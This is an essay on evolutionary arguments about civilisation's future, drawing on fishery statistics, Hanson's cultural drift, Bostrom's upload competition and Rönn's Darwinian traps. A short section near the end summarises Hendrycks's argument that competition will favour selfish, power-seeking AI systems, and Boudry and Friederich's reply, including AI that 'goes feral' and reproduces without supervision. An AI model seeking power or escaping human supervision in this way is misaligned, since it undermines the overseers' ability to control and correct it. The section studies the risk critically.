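*Management Effectiveness of the World's Marine Fisheries* reports that at least 28% of fish stocks were overexploited or depleted by 2008, and that management lagged far behind international standards. The share of stocks fished sustainably has fallen further since then, according to the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO). The table combines figures from FAO's *Marine fisheries*, FAO's *Indicator 14.4.1* and its 2026 report on the state of world fisheries, as summarised in Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026).

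| Year | Stocks at sustainable levels | Share of landings from those stocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 90% | – |
| 2019 | 64.6% | 82.5% |
| 2021 | 64.5% | 77.2% |
| 2023 | 62.4% | 72.6% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. FAO now covers 2,665 stocks, up from about 500, mostly because it separately counts many stocks it used to combine. Wyke (2026), in *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026*, says that the latest decline partly reflects such changes but also fits the long-term trend.

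A fish stock is overfished when it is smaller than the size that would support the largest lasting catch, which doesn't necessarily mean it is close to collapse. In a simple model, a stock grows fastest at half its full size, and at 30% of full size it still grows 84% as fast. The total wild catch has also stayed between 86 and 94 million tonnes a year since the late 1980s, according to FAO's *SOFIA 2026* (2026). But a steady catch doesn't prove that the sea is healthy, because fleets can maintain the catch for a time by moving to new stocks or fishing harder. These figures also don't measure other damage, such as harm to the seabed from trawling.

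The extent of overfishing varies widely by region. Robinet (2025), in *'Plenty of fish in the sea'?*, reports that fleets fish more than 90% of stocks sustainably off the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada, while more than half of all stocks off north-west Africa are overfished. Wyke's figure for sustainable fishing in the Mediterranean and Black Sea is only 45.7%. Melnychuk, Banobi and Hilborn (2013), in *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives*, point out that fleets in some regions take less than the largest catch that stocks could sustain.

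Tuna swim between the waters of different countries, so no government can protect them alone. International organisations set fishing limits for them, and Wyke reports that 91% of assessed tuna stocks are at sustainable levels. This is evidence against the idea that effective rules appear only within a single society.

Manuel Barange, who heads FAO's fisheries division, told Mongabay that insufficient management is the biggest problem, ahead of illegal fishing. But the regional comparison exaggerates what management achieves, because rich countries can afford scientists and patrols, and valuable stocks such as tuna repay the expense. Managing cheap fish such as West African sardinella may cost more than a poor country can afford. Wyke writes for the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable fisheries and so has an interest in showing that management works. Britten, Duarte and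 Worm (2021), in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, also warn that claims of an average recovery depend on how researchers combine stocks that differ greatly.

The global figures support Milan's criticism of Dawkins. The share of overfished stocks has risen from 10% to almost 38% since 1974, so people have not fished as prudent predators would. But Milan went too far in calling fisheries a terrible example of what people can do. In the best-managed waters, crews mostly keep to their catch limits even when they could earn more this year by exceeding them, because other people count the catch and punish those who cheat.

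## What evolutionary arguments can say about the future of civilisation

People draw very different conclusions from evolution about the future of civilisation. Some expect selection to eliminate self-destructive behaviour, while others think it has made such behaviour inescapable. Some fear that competition will gradually eliminate everything that doesn't help its owner survive, and others advise humanity to adapt to changes it can't control.

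### What selection on civilisations would require

All these arguments assume that selection can act on societies, or on civilisation as a whole. Whether selection can do this depends on what varies, what later societies inherit or copy, how many units compete, and whether successful units replace failed ones faster than the harm builds up.

| | Companies | Countries | Global civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
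| What varies | Products and methods | Laws, customs and technology | Nothing, since there is only one |
| How it passes on | Copying, hiring, takeovers | Upbringing, copying, conquest | Upbringing and teaching |
| Competing units | 300 million | 200 | 1 |
| Replacements per century | 1.5 billion or more | About 80 | None |

The last two rows follow from the numbers and lifespans that Waring and colleagues estimate, if the number of companies and countries stays constant.

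Global civilisation passes only one of the four tests. Its customs last from one generation to the next, but it has no rivals to differ from, and no other civilisation could replace it if it failed. Even single societies fit the theory poorly. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich class empires and human societies as marginal cases of natural selection because, although some grow faster than others, they don't reproduce in any clearly defined way. The Roman Empire, for example, grew mostly by absorbing its neighbours, not by founding similar empires.

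Companies do well on all four counts. Selection still doesn't stop them from damaging the climate, because a company that pollutes bears almost none of the harm.

### The hope that selection will remove self-destructive behaviour

A society that destroys the environment it depends on won't last. The optimistic argument is that if other societies take its place, only careful ones should eventually remain.

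Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes an optimistic view that he calls Panglossian. On this view, evolution has produced minds and language, and culture has since brought longer lives and greater wealth, so the trend will probably continue. Bostrom objects that the past record may be luck, since observers can't exist on planets where life failed early. He adds that even if progress was bound to happen until now, the conditions that produced it may not last.

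The hopeful argument works best for many small societies that each have their own land, but even there it can fail if they copy one another. Suppose a way of farming raises harvests for 50 years and then ruins the soil. If it never leaves its valley, people from careful valleys can resettle the ruined one. But if each valley that uses it passes it to another about every 20 years, the first will have passed it on two or three times before its own harvests fail, so the method spreads faster than failure can remove it. The industrial use of coal similarly spread from Britain to every inhabited continent long before the warming it caused did much noticeable harm.

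Waring and colleagues also consider whether the sequential selection proposed for Gaia could rescue the argument. They reply that it would be very slow and would have to overcome the much faster competition between human groups.

### A world with too few rival cultures

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that selection used to keep cultures on course but no longer does. In *Our Big Oops*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compares humanity to a driver who has to correct the steering often enough for the car's speed and the bends in the road. Selection provides the corrections, but only if cultures differ enough and fail often enough, given how fast their surroundings change and how fast they drift, or change in ways unrelated to success.

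By his account, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures three hundred years ago. War, famine and disease struck often, and neighbours quickly replaced a culture that had gone wrong. The world's population took about a thousand years to double, so old customs stayed useful for a long time. The peasant cultures later merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single culture that dominates the world's elites. The world economy now doubles in less than 20 years, and cultures rarely die out.

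Hanson accepts that technology and business methods are still improving at record rates, because people and firms can easily try new ones. He worries about norms that people can't easily change on their own, such as how many children to have. He thinks differences in birth rates are the main form of selection still acting on these norms. He predicts that the world's population will shrink, that innovation will stop, and that small religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, will dominate within a few centuries. The arithmetic is right, since a group of 400,000 that doubled every 20 years would reach eight billion in about 290 years. But the group would have to keep its customs and its birth rate while growing 20,000-fold.

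Survey evidence counts against part of this argument. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers from about 406,000 people in 76 countries, collected between 1981 and 2022. Countries moved further apart on 27 of 40 values. In each country's first survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child; in the latest, 18% and 49% did. However, countries in the same region became more alike, and the gaps on the values that diverged most stopped widening in the last few rounds.

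*Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart* suggests that wealth lets people act on values they already hold. In China, family customs in the rice-growing south and the wheat-growing north differed more in 2020 than in 1990, even though many people had left farming. But the article also notes that small languages are dying out and that birth rates tend to fall as countries modernise.

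Countries can diverge on many values and still converge on having few children, which is the custom that worries Hanson most and his clearest example of a culture going wrong. National averages are also weak evidence about whether elites have become more alike. And selection needs more than variety, since Australia and Pakistan could keep diverging for centuries without either replacing the other.

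Other critics doubt the forecast. The economist Charles Jones's model links a shrinking population to stagnation, but Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, which its author wrote after interviewing Hanson, points out that Jones says his results aren't a forecast. Boyd and Richerson also think that formal education and research institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

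It is also unclear why replacing today's dominant culture would count as a failure. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* objects that if the Amish take over from liberal societies, selection is working as it should. Hanson answered that people value things in their culture that would disappear with it, just as Romans who liked Roman culture had reason to prevent a Christian one from replacing it. His worry therefore rests on people's values, and the evolutionary theory only explains why those values might be in danger.

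One remedy Hanson considers is splitting the world into many small, insular groups, though he thinks this would be hard to enforce and would slow innovation. It also wouldn't protect a shared atmosphere. If 200 equal countries share the air, each bears 0.5% of the harm from its own emissions, whereas each of 20,000 equal societies would bear only 0.005% and have even less reason to limit them. More rivals would strengthen selection on birth rates or schooling, because a society lives with the results of its own customs in those areas, but wouldn't strengthen selection on emissions.

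### The fear that selection has doomed us

Pessimists think competition has already made humans incapable of restraint. Richerson, Boyd and Efferson (2024) begin *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* by claiming that people have evolved "culturally and perhaps genetically to be unsustainable".

Waring and colleagues describe two possible paths. On the first, societies cooperate more and more until they build global rules for managing the environment. On the second, rivalry over scarce resources favours increasingly aggressive societies and could end in nuclear war. They think selection favours the second path, but admit there isn't enough evidence yet to judge how realistic it is.

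The four tests also weaken this argument. Countries vary and copy one another, but 80 replacements in a century are too few to determine what governments do in the next 30 years. A country can also fall behind its rivals without dying out. If it gave up 0.1 percentage points of growth a year to protect the climate, it would be about 5% poorer after 50 years than it would otherwise have been, which is too little to threaten its existence. Selection between companies is much faster, but governments make many of the rules under which companies compete.

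Richerson and colleagues don't think the outcome is fixed either. They distinguish blind selection from "agentic" forces, in which people invent, choose and persuade. Polynesian voyagers with better boats probably survived more often and so passed on their designs, which is natural selection. But sailors can also try two boats and copy the better one without waiting for deaths at sea. After the world wars, governments set up the League of Nations and then the United Nations to prevent further wars, with partial success. Richerson and colleagues want climate policy to work the same way, with people acting before selection does. They warn that deliberate choices can also make matters worse when people pursue narrow or short-term goals.

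Even Waring and colleagues think that dealing with climate change requires far less cooperation than merging all societies into one. *Evolution and sustainability*, an overview of the journal issue that contains both papers, calls their "one planet problem" important and controversial. It contrasts their view with that of Erle Ellis, who argues that many past societies transformed themselves when they faced unprecedented challenges, and that today's societies are even better able to do so. His examples show that societies can change, but not that 200 governments can do so together.

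The overview also describes a less encouraging model by Safarzynska and Smaldino, in which global damage undermines cooperation within groups if it mainly harms the poor, as climate change does.

### Competition that wears away what people value

Bostrom's main concern is a future in which civilisation survives but loses everything that makes it worthwhile. He imagines that people can copy their minds into computers as "uploads", which can then copy themselves. To save effort, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, such as those for arithmetic, language or personal decisions. Uploads that prefer to think for themselves are less efficient, so they gradually lose out to their competitors. The result could be a rich and complex society in which nobody is conscious. In his second scenario, the workers are conscious but do only repetitive work, because friendship,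 humour and play no longer help them compete.

Bostrom thinks present conditions make it hard to imagine population growth pushing incomes down to subsistence. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks, but few men care about that. People also take years to grow up. Both facts slow population growth, which has allowed incomes to rise. Uploads could double their numbers in days, and would keep doing so until most of them could barely afford to exist.

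Art and play might survive because they are hard-to-fake signs of ability, like a peacock's tail. Bostrom doubts this, since an auditor might be able to verify the same ability with fewer resources.

Bostrom distinguishes two ways a group can lose such a competition: it can die out, or its share of all wealth can shrink. Suppose people who value leisure and friendship own 99% of all wealth, and relentless competitors own the rest. If the first group's wealth grows by 1% a year and the competitors' by 2%, the two groups are equally rich after about 470 years. The first group is then more than a hundred times richer than it was at the start, but its share keeps shrinking. Bostrom thinks the competitors might eventually seize its property. Even if they didn't, he would consider the outcome a disaster, because they would use up resources that could have supported better lives.

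A tax could prevent this by taking one percentage point off the competitors' growth, which would keep the shares at 99% and 1%. But a country that introduced the tax alone would grow more slowly than its rivals, so selection would then act between countries. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution in the long run. This could be a world government, a stable alliance or even a moral code that enforces itself.

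The scenario passes the four tests mostly because Bostrom assumes uploads that differ from one another, copy themselves almost perfectly, exist in vast numbers and replace their rivals quickly. Human societies fall far short on all four counts, so the argument is much weaker for today's world. Bostrom claims only that confidence in a good outcome is unjustified, not that either scenario will happen.

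Bostrom's remedy also conflicts with Hanson's diagnosis. Bostrom wants a world without rivals at the top, because rivals would outcompete anyone who showed restraint. Hanson thinks that without rivals, mistakes go uncorrected. A singleton could protect the atmosphere, but if it imposed a disastrous farming policy everywhere, there would be no neighbour with a better policy to copy. Bostrom says a singleton could interfere very little and leave room for experiments, which would preserve some variety.

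*Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, Rönn's summary of his book *The Darwinian Trap*, applies similar reasoning to the present. Rönn uses the term "Darwinian demons" for selection pressures that lead to short-sighted behaviour with widespread bad effects. His examples include cancer, corporate fraud, tax havens and grade inflation. He also argues that societies that ruthlessly exploit resources outcompete the others, and that at some point a country can't opt out of the resulting arms race.

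These examples don't all have the same cause. Cancer cells inherit mutations and multiply faster than their neighbours, which is natural selection in the strict sense. A college that inflates its grades may be giving students what they pay for, without having replaced any stricter college. The distinction matters because people, unlike cancer cells, can change their behaviour as soon as the incentives change.

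Fear of competition alone can also start an arms race. Rönn mentions the scientists at Los Alamos, who believed they were racing Germany to build an atomic bomb, though Germany had given up any serious attempt by 1942. In Bostrom's scenarios, societies might similarly give up what they value before any rival has overtaken them.

### Selection on AI systems

In 2023, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks extended this reasoning to artificial intelligence. As Boudry and Friederich summarise his argument, AI systems differ, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones, which satisfies Lewontin's three principles. Hendrycks therefore expects competition to favour selfish systems that seek power. Animals sometimes evolve altruism because it helps their relatives or brings help in return, but he thinks neither reason is likely to apply to AI systems far more capable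 than humans.

Boudry and Friederich reply that natural selection is blind, whereas people direct the development of AI. Breeders have made dogs docile by choosing which ones reproduce, and developers and customers can likewise choose obedient AI systems, even in a ruthless market. Engineers can also redesign a system from scratch or borrow ideas from a competitor, which makes the process even less like natural selection. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

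Their distinction is important, but directed selection favours whatever suits the people who do the choosing, which may harm others. Rönn cites a 2016 study of self-driving cars in which most participants thought the cars should protect everyone, including pedestrians, even if this harmed the people inside. They were much less willing to buy such a car themselves.

### Adapting to change instead of controlling it

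*A Darwinian Guide to Surviving the Anthropocene*, which builds on books by the biologists Salvatore Agosta and Daniel Brooks, argues that humanity can't stop, reverse or even slow climate change. It argues that people should instead adapt, like any other species, because evolution has brought life through every earlier upheaval and "has never failed".

Evolution can be said never to have failed only in the sense that some life has always survived. More than 99% of species that have ever lived are extinct. According to the guide itself, evolution is indifferent to the fate of any given species, so the survival of life as a whole is no reason to expect civilisation to survive. New species take millions of years to replace those lost in a mass extinction, which is too long to help people whose civilisation has collapsed.

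People can also slow climate change. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by about 0.45 °C. Emitting 40 billion tonnes a year therefore warms it by about 0.018 °C a year, and halving emissions would roughly halve that rate. Slower change is easier to adapt to, as the earlier model of animals in a warming climate showed.

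The guide's practical advice is better than this premise. It recommends moving people from crowded cities into rural areas, building local economies that reuse their materials, and living within the planet's limits. It also points out that variation with no immediate use can help a species survive when conditions change, which is a good reason for societies to keep their options open. But these measures require planning and agreement, which other species can't manage. Consuming less would also slow climate change, which adaptation alone does not do. A sea wall protects a city from the rising sea, but the city can keep emitting as much as before, like the animals that evolved to tolerate their own pollution.

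### From "is selected" to "is good"

Correctly predicting what selection will favour doesn't show that the result is desirable. Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, explained why in his 1893 Oxford lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but pointed out that immoral ones had too: "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist."

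He blamed some of the confusion on the phrase "survival of the fittest", because "fittest" suggests "best". If the northern hemisphere grew cold enough, he wrote, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. They would survive because they suited the cold, but that wouldn't make them better than oak trees. Similarly, Bostrom writes that if a plague killed all mammals, the germs would have proved fitter, but the outcome wouldn't be good.

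Concluding that something is good because selection favours it assumes that whatever selection favours is good. The lichens and the plague are reasons to reject that premise. So is evolutionary suicide, which shows that selection can favour what is bad even by the standards of someone who cares only about survival.

The opposite inference, that whatever selection favours is bad, also fails. Parents who feed their children are doing what selection favours, and they are right to do it. Huxley came close to calling whatever selection favours bad when he wrote that goodness is "in all respects" opposed to what succeeds in the struggle for existence, and that society makes moral progress by combating nature's process. John Dewey, in an 1898 essay also called *Evolution and Ethics*, argued that some of Huxley's own expressions in the lecture show that he didn't see the opposition as absolute. In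 *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), the critic Leslie Stephen had a more practical worry, that humans might lose a fight against the whole of nature.

Selection can still limit which values last. As Hanson notes, anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. A society that protects its forests but leaves no successors can't go on protecting them. But selection would equally favour successors that felled the forests if those successors had more children, so the reason for protecting the forests has to come from something other than selection.
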